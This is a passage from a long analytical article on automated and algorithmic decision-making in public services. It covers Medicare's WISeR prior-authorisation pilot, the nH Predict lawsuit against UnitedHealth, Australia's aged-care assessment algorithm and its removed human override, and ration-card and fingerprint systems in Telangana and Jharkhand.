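Genzeon told CMS that it took full responsibility and had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical review. Even if the review was unaffected, a patient in Arizona could hardly have appealed a decision that had not been sent.

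Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready, and planned to approve every request automatically until it was. Automatic approval could protect patients only if their doctors could submit requests, and in March doctors in Ohio still complained of waiting weeks for an answer.

### How Medicare pays the reviewers

CMS pays each company a percentage of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. If the patient wins on appeal, the company loses its payment for that case. CMS also pays less to companies that score poorly for speed and accuracy. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims receive only the cost of their reviews, so they earn nothing extra by refusing a claim.

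The two penalties are probably small. KFF reports that in 2022, doctors and patients appealed 6.4% of the requests that traditional Medicare denied under its older prior authorisation rules, and won 28.7% of those appeals. At those rates, a WISeR company would lose its payment on about 2% of denials. EFF found that low quality scores reduce payments by 5% to 10%, and a company could make up for a 10% cut by denying requests worth 11% more. But doctors may appeal WISeR denials more often than the earlier ones, and CMS can remove a company from the programme. The company also earns nothing for denying a request that succeeds when the doctor resubmits it.

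Under these incentives, the clinician who is supposed to protect patients from a wrong denial works for a company that profits from denials. Like the staff of Australia's Robodebt scheme, a WISeR reviewer could have the power to stop a wrong decision and still be under pressure not to. The incentives don't prove that any clinician denied a request for financial reasons.

### What the Texas physicians changed

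Of every 100 requests in Texas, 62 were approved at first. Physicians then approved 22 of the remaining 38, or 58%, which raised the total to 84. Physician review therefore changed many outcomes in Texas, whereas Australian aged care assessors had no power to change their system's result.

If the software recommended refusing all 38 requests, the 58% approval rate means the company's own physicians thought it was wrong more often than right. If it only passed on requests that it could not approve, 22 approvals would be expected from a cautious system. Some approvals may also have come after a doctor supplied a missing document. The figures, which the Washington Post first reported, cover a short period in one state and don't show whether the 16 refusals were right.

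These results look very different from those in Washington, where Virtix approved fewer than half of the requests it decided. The two companies worked under the same programme, but they may have received different kinds of request. CMS could find out how much of the difference depends on the reviewer by having both companies review the same few hundred files.

Some doctors believe that clinicians are signing off on mistakes made by AI. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, and that the denial cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a denial about the middle of the back. The chief executive of Humata, the Oklahoma company, said he hadn't heard of any AI hallucinations. A hurried person could also have made either mistake. But if the doctors' accounts are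 accurate, the required clinician review failed in both cases, because anyone who compared the denial with the patient's file should have noticed the mismatch.

The same executive said that the system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. This figure excludes every request that the company thinks the data do not support, so it is not the overall approval rate. It also implies that 12% of the requests the company considers justified are not approved immediately.

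### How long patients waited

CMS requires an answer within three days, or one day if the request is urgent. In April 2026, the University of Washington's hospitals waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers to both urgent and non-urgent requests, according to Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. Cantwell, a Democratic senator, opposes WISeR, and hospitals that lose income from it have reasons to stress the delays. But CMS's own records, which EFF obtained, also describe many late answers and one request that went unanswered for 83 days.

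CMS has told members of Congress that decisions take between less than a day and about three days. Part of the disagreement may be about when the wait is counted as over. A doctor cannot schedule the procedure until a tracking number arrives, some time after the company decides, so the company can meet its deadline while the patient is still waiting.

Appeal statistics count a case like Michael Edgerly's as one that the process corrected. Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain, applied for an injection and received a denial on 4 March. He received an approval on 30 March, more than seven weeks after he first applied. He tried to pay for the injection himself, but the provider refused while the appeal was under way. He couldn't drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise with his wife.

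### Patients who never made a request

The first independent study of WISeR's effects compared the pilot states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from 2024 to mid-2026. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Services that CMS planned to include but never did did not change significantly, which suggests that prior authorisation caused the fall.

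The reduction in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the reduction in the other services went from 21% to 18%. Doctors may have learned how to meet the requirements, or the companies may have fixed their early problems.

A fall in use could mean that fewer patients had pointless procedures or that fewer got the treatment they needed. The physician Jeff Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, leans towards the first reading. He argues that requiring approval for elective procedures with no clear evidence of benefit can save money and spare patients side effects. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, told Brown University School of Public Health (*Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026) that her team cannot yet tell whether the missing care was "wasteful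 or necessary". Doctors may never have requested some of it because the paperwork was too much trouble. No clinician reviews those cases and nobody can appeal them, so even a perfect review of every denial would miss any resulting harm.

### The dispute over WISeR

Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, says the pilot's purpose is "not to deny care" but to protect patients from unscrupulous doctors. Abe Sutton, whose office runs the pilot, told KFF Health News that it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. He acknowledged that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse. CMS has said it will audit the companies and may exempt doctors whose requests it nearly always approves. Letters from CMS show that the agency noticed problems within weeks and threatened to withhold payment in Ohio.

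CMS has good reason to worry about skin substitutes. Medicare spent $10.3 billion on them in 2024, about 20 times as much as in 2019. KFF points out that most of the increase came from higher prices, which prior authorisation does not affect directly. CMS has separately changed how it pays for skin substitutes and expects this to cut spending on them by nearly 90%. Of the people who received a treatment in 2024 that is now subject to WISeR, about 9% had skin substitutes and 86% had treatment for orthopaedic pain. Most patients who now need approval are therefore not receiving the product behind the increase in spending.

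The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. It also found that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. In this ruling, the GAO did not assess whether the denials were right.

The ruling gave opponents a faster route to a repeal vote, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the resolution. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines. A month earlier, a House committee with a Republican majority had approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the bill containing it stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

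### nH Predict and the date of the next review

UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, began using a contractor called naviHealth in 2019 and bought it the following year. naviHealth manages care for people who leave hospital but still need nursing or rehabilitation. Its software, nH Predict, uses data on similar past patients to estimate how long someone will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much function they will regain and what help they will need afterwards.

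In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in *Lokken*, alleging that it used the nH Predict software instead of physicians to end coverage. The health news site STAT reported that month that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the software's estimate, and later within 1%, which is about five hours on a 20-day stay. An employee with such a target would still have the authority to approve a longer stay but could be marked down for doing so. The court has made no finding on whether the targets existed or affected anyone's care.

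UnitedHealth gives a different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, who alone can deny it. UnitedHealth states that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

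But the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient should stay. The software could therefore affect how long patients stay even if no physician sees its estimate, because each review is another opportunity to end coverage. As an invented example, suppose each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending a patient's stay. A patient with four reviews would then face a risk of about 19%. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the dates using their own clinical judgement, and Medicare requires regular assessments anyway, so it is unclear how much the estimate matters.

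### What the *Lokken* court has ordered

In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make its decisions. The court could therefore rule for either side without deciding whether any denial was medically wrong.

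The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over evidence that could show whether its human review was nominal. It covers:

- documents on how nH Predict works, and on whether UnitedHealth designed it to replace physicians' decisions;
- performance evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this type of care;
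- savings that UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth;
- the work of its internal AI Review Board.

Some of these documents go back to 2017 so that the plaintiffs can compare incentives before and after the software was introduced. The court refused to make the company produce nH Predict's source code, data and rules. It postponed the question of whether UnitedHealth used the software to make coverage decisions.

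The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This supports the plaintiffs' suspicion but does not isolate the software's effect, because UnitedHealth gained a new contractor, new staff and new procedures at the same time.

UnitedHealth won an extension of its deadline for producing the documents from 30 March to 29 April, Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) later gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence supporting a class action. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026)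 objects that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. The documents may eventually establish what managers told staff to do, but they will not be public, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

### Cigna and the inspector general

The time reviewers spend on each case can reveal more than a company's description of its procedures. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A fixed-rule program compared each treatment with a list of accepted diagnoses, and doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment and applied only after patients had received treatment. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a class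 action over the practice to proceed.

In June 2026, the inspector general of the US health department published two reports on insurers' denials of care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS Health denied requests for this care at higher rates than other insurers, and both reports raised concerns about naviHealth's role, according to Becker's in *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth's defamation lawsuit against the Guardian* (2026). In July, two senators asked the three companies for more information about AI-driven denials.

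A high denial rate may reflect which requests an insurer receives as well as how strictly it judges them. KFF's figures for 2024 show why the rates are hard to compare:

| Insurer | Requests per 100 enrollees | Share denied | Denials per 100 enrollees |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 100 | 12.8% | About 13 |
| Humana | 220 | 5.8% | About 13 |
| Elevance | 300 | 4.2% | About 13 |
| Centene | 290 | 12.3% | About 36 |

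UnitedHealth denied three times the share of requests that Elevance did, but the two insurers denied about the same number per 100 people covered. UnitedHealth requires approval for fewer services, so a larger share of its requests may be doubtful. Elevance's lower rate could come from requiring approval for many routine treatments that it nearly always approves.

### What an overturn rate measures

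Insurers made 52.8 million prior authorisation decisions in Medicare Advantage in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. These figures cover all prior authorisation, whether or not an insurer used AI.

Insurers overturned about 380,000 of 4.1 million denials, or 9%, so the common shorthand "insurers overturn 80% of denials" is wrong. The *Lokken* complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the reversal of more than 90% of appealed denials. One of the inspector general's 2026 reports puts the overturn rate for care after a hospital stay at 95%, but none of these percentages measures how often the original decisions were wrong.

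It is not known how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong, so the table below uses four different assumptions about that number. For simplicity, it counts every overturned denial as wrong and every denial upheld on appeal as right.

| Unappealed denials that were wrong (assumed) | All wrong denials | As a share of all denials | Wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
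| None | 380,000 | 9% | 100% |
| 10% | 740,000 | 18% | 51% |
| 50% | 2.2 million | 54% | 17% |
| 80.7% | 3.3 million | 80.7% | 11.5% |

The overturn rate is 80.7% in every row, but appeals catch every mistake in the first row and miss almost nine out of ten in the last.

The bottom row assumes that people who appeal are typical of everyone with a denial, but they probably aren't, because a doctor's office that can't appeal everything will choose the cases it expects to win. This would make the overturn rate higher than the error rate among all denials. Some overturned denials also weren't mistakes when the insurer made them. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document the doctor later supplied. On the other hand, an insurer that hears appeals against its own decisions may uphold some wrong ones.

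For the same reasons, insurers can't be ranked by their overturn rates. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials and Kaiser 51.0%. Centene may make more mistakes or be more willing to correct them. Kaiser's figure covers only the 1.6% of its denials that patients and doctors appealed.

### Why few people appeal

The fact that nobody challenged nearly nine out of ten of an insurer's denials would be good evidence for those denials only if patients who were wrongly denied usually appealed. Accounts from WISeR show several ways patients drop out, none of which would necessarily lead to an appeal. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one injection, and told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for treatment in future. A New Jersey doctor's patient went to hospital for more expensive care before the approval arrived. In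 Washington, the company's portal showed a request only to the employee who had submitted it, so nobody else could follow it up when that person was away.

Appeal figures also omit wrong denials that clinics correct by resubmission. If a clinic sends the same records again and gets approval, the number of appeals does not rise, even though the patient had to wait.

Measuring how many denials are wrong requires a random sample that includes denials nobody appealed. For a 2022 report, the inspector general examined such a sample of 250 prior authorisation denials, issued by large Medicare Advantage insurers in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the overturn rate on appeal of about 80%, but if the same share had applied to the 4.1 million denials in 2024, insurers would have wrongly refused more than 500,000 requests.

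## Australian aged care assessors who could not change the result

In Australia, software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) uses a rules-based algorithm to set the funding level and priority of each older person assessed for care at home. Since 1 November 2025, the law has not let assessors replace the result, even if they are sure it is wrong. By contrast, a clinician who reviews a request for a US insurer can at least approve it.

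### From the interview to a funding level

Support at Home is the national programme that pays for nursing, showering and other help so that older people can stay out of residential care. An assessor visits or phones the person and enters the answers into the IAT. Where needed, the assessor also uses some of 11 clinically validated tests, such as those for memory and mobility. Officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that a complex assessment could take up to three hours and that about 24% took place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

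One algorithm then sets the person's classification, which determines the funding, and another sets their priority in the queue for it. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the classification algorithm:

1. what the person can do;
2. how well their needs are already being met;
3. "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than others with similar answers.

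The Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, specify the first two layers but not the regression equations used in the third, which are formulas that give each factor a statistical weight.

An official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision but can't change the algorithm's result. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the delegate was. Julia Atkinson, who oversees home support operations at the department, replied that the delegate was a "check and balance" who made sure that assessors had filled in the tool properly.

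Assessors can also type notes, which they draw on to write a support plan, but the algorithm does not use them. Suppose a woman can wash, dress and cook but has twice left the gas on overnight. If none of the scored questions covers this, the assessor can record it in the notes, but that will not change her funding.

### How assessors lost the override

In a small 2022 trial, in which actors played the older people, assessors could override the algorithm. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early departmental guidance promised them the same power in the real system.

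The released papers show how the department told assessors otherwise in the last days before launch. An email of 14 October 2025 says that by law, delegates must classify people by the criteria in the Rules. A message drafted for 31 October announces a new edition of the assessment manual that "clarifies" when assessors may override the result. Assessors could still override it to recommend residential care or a short-term service such as end-of-life support, but not to move someone from, say, level 3 of ongoing home support to level 4.

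Officials also prepared answers to likely questions. One question, which begins "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", is how the department knows the algorithm will be right. The suggested answer is that the algorithm draws on more than 22,000 assessments and that the department will monitor it. Another question is whether assessors can override the result for First Nations people. The suggested answer is that they cannot, but that they should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

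The override function stayed in the software, but anyone who used it had to give a reason. The department planned to raise uses outside the guidance with the assessor's employer as part of managing its contract. An assessor could therefore have the knowledge, the time and the means to override a result, but lack the authority, which is the fourth condition for real review.

It is less clear who took that authority away, and when. Officials told the April hearing that the decision was "made by government", and The Medical Republic dates it to the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, more than a year before the manual changed. Liao reports that it emerged at another hearing that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates before the override was removed.

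### What happened to 989 requests for review

An older person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department to review it. Between November 2025 and early June 2026 the department received 989 requests, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. Liao gives the outcomes:

| Status in early June 2026 | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
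| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Finalised, outcome not published | 65 |
| **All finalised requests** | **606** |
| Not yet finalised | 383 |

The 65 is the gap between the published categories, which add up to 541, and the published total of 606.

Of the 224 decisions that the department either affirmed or changed, it changed 59%. If the missing 65 also ended in one of those two ways, the true share could be from 46% to 68%. People chose whether to ask for a review, so, as with insurance appeals, the figure is weak evidence about the decisions that nobody challenged. Assessors completed just over 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, about 117,000 people would have been assessed in the first seven months, and fewer than one in 100 of them asked for a review.

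The 59% also doesn't measure how often the algorithm was wrong in the cases that reached a reviewer. According to the department's papers, the Rules don't allow anyone to approve an ongoing classification other than the one the algorithm produces. If this restricts reviewers as much as it restricts assessors, most of the 132 changes probably came from new or corrected answers. The 92 affirmed decisions could then include cases where the person's answers were all accurate but their funding was too low for their needs, because a reviewer would have had no grounds to change it.

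More people withdrew their request than got a different decision. Some may have obtained a new assessment instead, and others may have given up, moved into residential care or died. Without the reasons, it is impossible to tell how many of the 215 withdrawals reflected a good outcome for the person.

The number of requests per month rose roughly tenfold, which shows that many more people were unhappy with their result. But the funding levels, the law and the publicity all changed when the algorithm took over, so the increase can't be attributed to the missing override alone.

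### Waiting for an assessment, for care and for a review

The review comes after a long wait. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office in *Aged care single assessment system*. After the assessment, people wait again for funding, and how long they wait depends on the priority the algorithm gives them. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait. It is not known whether earlier help would have kept him alive.

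Reviews were slow at first. By the April hearing, the department had finalised 181 of about 800 requests and changed the decision in 24 of them. It finalised another 425 over about the next two months, and by June the number of open requests had fallen from around 620 to 383. People still waiting received the funding level set by the algorithm, which does the most harm to those whose condition is getting worse.

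### The case for consistency

The department mainly argues that the old system treated similar people differently. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the April hearing that people with similar clinical needs got "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. He also pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

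Differences in health alone can't easily explain the regional gap, so it is a fair reason to distrust unlimited discretion. The human overseers in the European hiring and lending experiment also brought their own biases to a fair model's recommendations. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people can also leave funding unused when no local provider has staff to send.

Money is also limited, so every dollar that an override adds to one person's care is unavailable to somebody else in the queue. In *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, the Inspector-General of Aged Care accepts that the IAT's purpose is consistency. But she thinks several features of the programme also ration care and limit spending. She argues that this is a false economy, because people who wait for help at home decline and end up in hospital or residential care sooner.

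Consistency is also not the same as accuracy. An algorithm that gives everyone with advanced dementia too little is perfectly consistent.

The department says that the results depend on what assessors enter. *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, in The Medical Republic, reports that Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the algorithm can get a result badly wrong even when the assessor's answers are correct. A delegate could request a correction to a mistaken assessment within 42 days, but nobody on the escalation path had a remedy when accurate answers produced the wrong level.

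This gives assessors an incentive to enter false answers. If an assessor is certain that a man needs level 5, she can get him that level only by changing an answer, even if the original was true. The department would later use that record to refine the algorithm.

### What the trials had tested

The department defends the algorithm by citing a live trial of the IAT's questions in 2023, which collected 22,002 assessments, and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. Critics say the algorithm was never trialled. Both claims can be true, because the trials involved earlier versions. Officials confirmed in 2026 that the current algorithm had no live trial before launch, according to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a statement by The Nationals, an opposition party.

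The 2023 trial was also narrower than the department's use of it suggests. The consultancy Taylor Fry assessed whether the data were fit for building a classification system that would operate alongside funding decisions. In its report, which is among the released papers, it considered it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and the department's freedom to keep one was an "important consideration" in its opinion.

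Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the tests for depression or incontinence, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. Assessors rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

A critique in Aged Care Insite adds that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that the errors compound. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right only 57% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem because few people take every test and a small error in one score may not change the funding level. The article's more serious objection is that no study has examined how well the assessments predict the services people go on to need, so the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would.

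### The Ombudsman and the lessons of Robodebt

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on the IAT on 26 October 2026. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The report criticised how the department made, explained and checked decisions, and that criticism would stand even if nearly all the decisions were right. It did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong.

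The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry into the debt scheme described earlier. Recommendation 17.1 asks the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. Wherever an agency automates decisions, it calls for:

- a clear path for people to seek review;
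- a plain-language explanation, on the department's website, of how the process works;
- access to the business rules and algorithms, so that independent experts can examine them.

Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, both technically and for fairness, bias and ease of use. It is addressed to the Commonwealth as a whole, so a single department could hardly meet it alone.

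The department had anticipated the problem of access to the algorithm. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email about recommendation 17.1 that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but noted that the Rules left out the third layer's equations. A year later the Ombudsman called the IAT a "technological black box". Both descriptions are reasonable, because a fixed formula is easy to inspect, but only for people who have it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

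A daughter who thinks her mother's level is too low needs to know which answers the assessor entered and how they led to the result. Publishing the formula would not be enough by itself. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that people often don't know the reasoning behind their scores. Without that reasoning, she can't tell whether the assessor overlooked her mother's falls or recorded them correctly but they didn't change the result. She has 28 days to work out what to object to.

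Neither recommendation requires that a person can override the algorithm. A department could publish every equation, offer a prompt review and submit to regular audits, and its assessors would still have to pass on results they believed were wrong. Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the IAT to Robodebt. Unlike Robodebt's staff, who could in theory stop a wrong notice, IAT assessors had no power to correct a result.

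### Monitoring overrides but not disagreement

The department promised to monitor the algorithm's results and assessors' use of the override function. Tracking overrides could identify assessors who broke the new rule, but it could no longer show much about the algorithm. Once assessors have to accept every ongoing classification, the override rate will be close to zero however well the algorithm performs. At the April hearing, officials couldn't say how many times delegates had challenged a result.

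The department could have asked assessors to record, before running the algorithm, the level they would have chosen. This would not have affected funding or let anyone override the result. A few months of records would have shown where assessors' levels differed most from the algorithm's, for example for people with dementia or in remote areas, and whether the algorithm's levels were generally lower. The records would not have shown which level was right, but the department could have used them to choose cases for independent experts to review.

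Instead, it learned about problems mainly from complaints. The Inspector-General considers this an inadequate safeguard for older people's rights because it puts the burden on people who may be frail, traumatised or unable to cope with a formal process, and it works only after harm has happened.

### Attempts to restore human judgement

The responses so far differ in how much power they give back:

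| Date | Response | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | Priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease | Faster assessment for one diagnosis |
| Mid-2026 | Escalation route for complex cases | Assessors can change the inputs, but the algorithm still sets the funding |
| Mid-2026 | Senate passes an override bill | Assessors could vary the result if the House of Representatives also passed it |
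| 26 October 2026 | Ombudsman recommends a change in the law | Delegates could substitute their own decision |
| November 2026 | Senate committee recommends an override | Clinicians could override the algorithm |
| January 2027 (expected) | Review route for exceptional circumstances | Depends on how narrowly the government defines "exceptional" |

Motor neurone disease gradually paralyses people, often within a few years, so a priority that was right at the assessment can be badly out of date a few months later. The patient organisation MND Australia had argued in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (April 2026) that an inquiry into complaints alone would miss the flaws in the algorithm itself. The fast track is a fixed trigger for one well-known danger, so it does nothing for people with other fast-moving illnesses, such as some cancers.

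The escalation route for complex cases helps when the assessor left something out, but not in Ryan's case, where correct answers produce the wrong result. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the route "a sensible approach" but asked for clearer appeal rights and a way to account for needs that change after the assessment.

The override bill, introduced by opposition senator Anne Ruston, goes furthest. It would let assessors vary a result on clinical grounds, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a reassessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong. According to The Nationals, the bill passed the Senate before Parliament's winter break, with only the governing Labor Party against. Labor controls the House, and in November the Senate committee was still calling for a change in the law.

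That committee, the Senate Community Affairs References Committee, began its *Support at Home Program* inquiry three days after the programme launched. According to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026), the committee's interim report linked flawed scoring to severe delays and to people entering hospital or residential care too early. *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (Cedar News, 2026) reports that the committee also wants a review of how much people pay towards their care.

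The Ombudsman recommended letting delegates replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation route. It has some reason for caution about the best-interests ground, since more funding is nearly always in a person's interests and overrides on that ground could bring back the old differences between regions. Requiring delegates to record a reason and get a supervisor's approval would limit that risk. Hotline workers in Allegheny County needed such approval for some overrides, and they still departed from faulty scores more often than from correct ones.

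An override would help the person whose assessor uses it, but, as Yesil points out, it would not fix the scoring. The next person with the same answers would get the same result and would need an assessor who noticed the problem and was willing to object. The government has announced an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

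## Cases from food aid, cash aid and refugee registration

An older Australian whose classification is too low still gets some funding. Decisions in ration and refugee systems are often only yes or no, so one mistake can deprive a family of all its subsidised grain or leave a person without an identity card.

The southern Indian state of Telangana uses machine learning to judge which government records belong to the same person. The eastern Indian state of Jharkhand and Kenya's identity card offices compare fingerprints instead. In each place, a fixed rule then turns the match into a decision. In Telangana, for example, a family that appears to own a car gets no ration card.

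### A rickshaw puller and a car owner

Since 2016, Telangana officials who decide on ration cards have had to consult a system called Samagra Vedika, which searches up to 30 government databases. Because these databases record names and addresses differently, the system estimates whether two records describe the same person. If a close enough match suggests that a family breaks a rule, such as the ban on owning a four-wheeled vehicle, the system tags the family as ineligible.

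The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living. She lost her ration card in 2016. Officials took four years to process her renewal application, then rejected it in 2021 because the software had matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

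Officials could agree with the software without giving reasons or evidence, but they had to supply both to override it. The rules still required an in-person check, but Bee says nobody came to her home.

With help from a local charity, Bee found the car's registration number and its real owner. The officials accepted that the match was wrong but refused her again, saying her family's income was too high. The Reporters' Collective, the Indian journalists' group behind the investigation, found that the income claim was untrue and says she had by then waited more than seven years for her rations. Her appeal corrected the error but didn't restore her food, because the same officials could still refuse her for another reason.

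Another woman, Maher Bee, went to court after officials rejected her family on the false ground that they owned a car. Polio had paralysed her husband's left leg and he could not drive. In November 2023 the High Court of Telangana found her eligible for a card "whenever" the state next issued new ones, so she won the case but did not get food immediately.

### What the recheck found

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Samagra Vedika did not cause all of these losses, since the state began using it only in 2016. The Caravan links the cancellations to a search for duplicates after the state added Aadhaar numbers, from India's biometric identity system, to its ration database.

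In April 2022, the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered the state to check all the cancelled cards in the field. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) takes its title from the judges' rebuke to the state. According to the Deccan Herald, the court had heard that officials applied 17 criteria before cancelling a card.

By July 2022, the latest month with public figures, the state had received 491,899 applications for a recheck and decided 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those decided.

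As with insurance appeals, that percentage is weak evidence about the cases nobody brought back, which here make up about three-quarters of the cancelled cards. It may also misstate how many of the rechecked cards the state had wrongly cancelled. Some families may have become eligible after losing their card, which would make the figure too high. But a refusal like Bismillah Bee's would count as a correct cancellation, which would make it too low.

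The state has said that its software links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of those errors. Even if this is true, a large share of the families the software excludes could be eligible. Suppose the software checks 100,000 families, of whom 5,000 own a car. It correctly identifies all 5,000 but also wrongly tags 4,750 (5%) of the other 95,000 as car owners. The error rate across all cases is only 4.75%, but nearly half of the excluded families have no car.

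Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's information technology department, told the reporters that the old in-person checks had been opaque and led to corruption. He said several departments had tested Samagra Vedika on samples and found it very accurate. Outsiders could not check this claim because the state refused to release the source code, citing the rights of the company that built the system. Amnesty International (2024) argues that buying such systems from private companies makes them harder to investigate and leaves people with "little to no access to remedy".

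The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that Telangana was using the same technology in January 2024 to vet applications for new ration cards. India's Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution has told parliament that it advises states to verify cases properly but has no data on how many cards they have cancelled because of electronic identity checks.

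### Fingerprints at the ration shop

Jharkhand began putting fingerprint readers in its ration shops in August 2016. In most shops, the dealer enters the ration card number, the device lists the family members whose Aadhaar numbers are linked to the card, and one of them scans a finger. If three attempts fail, the customer can ask for a one-time code by text message.

The code requires a phone, and in 2017 rural Jharkhand had only 40 phone connections for every 100 people. It also didn't help families without a linked number, because the device had nobody to list. They had to apply at a special camp or a government office. Even a dealer who had known them for years couldn't link their number or override the machine.

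Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, measured the effects by working with the state to randomise which of 132 sub-districts got the readers first. 87 sub-districts got them early and 45 got them later. The researchers surveyed a panel of 3,840 ration recipients and compared their answers with the state's records of grain sent to the shops.

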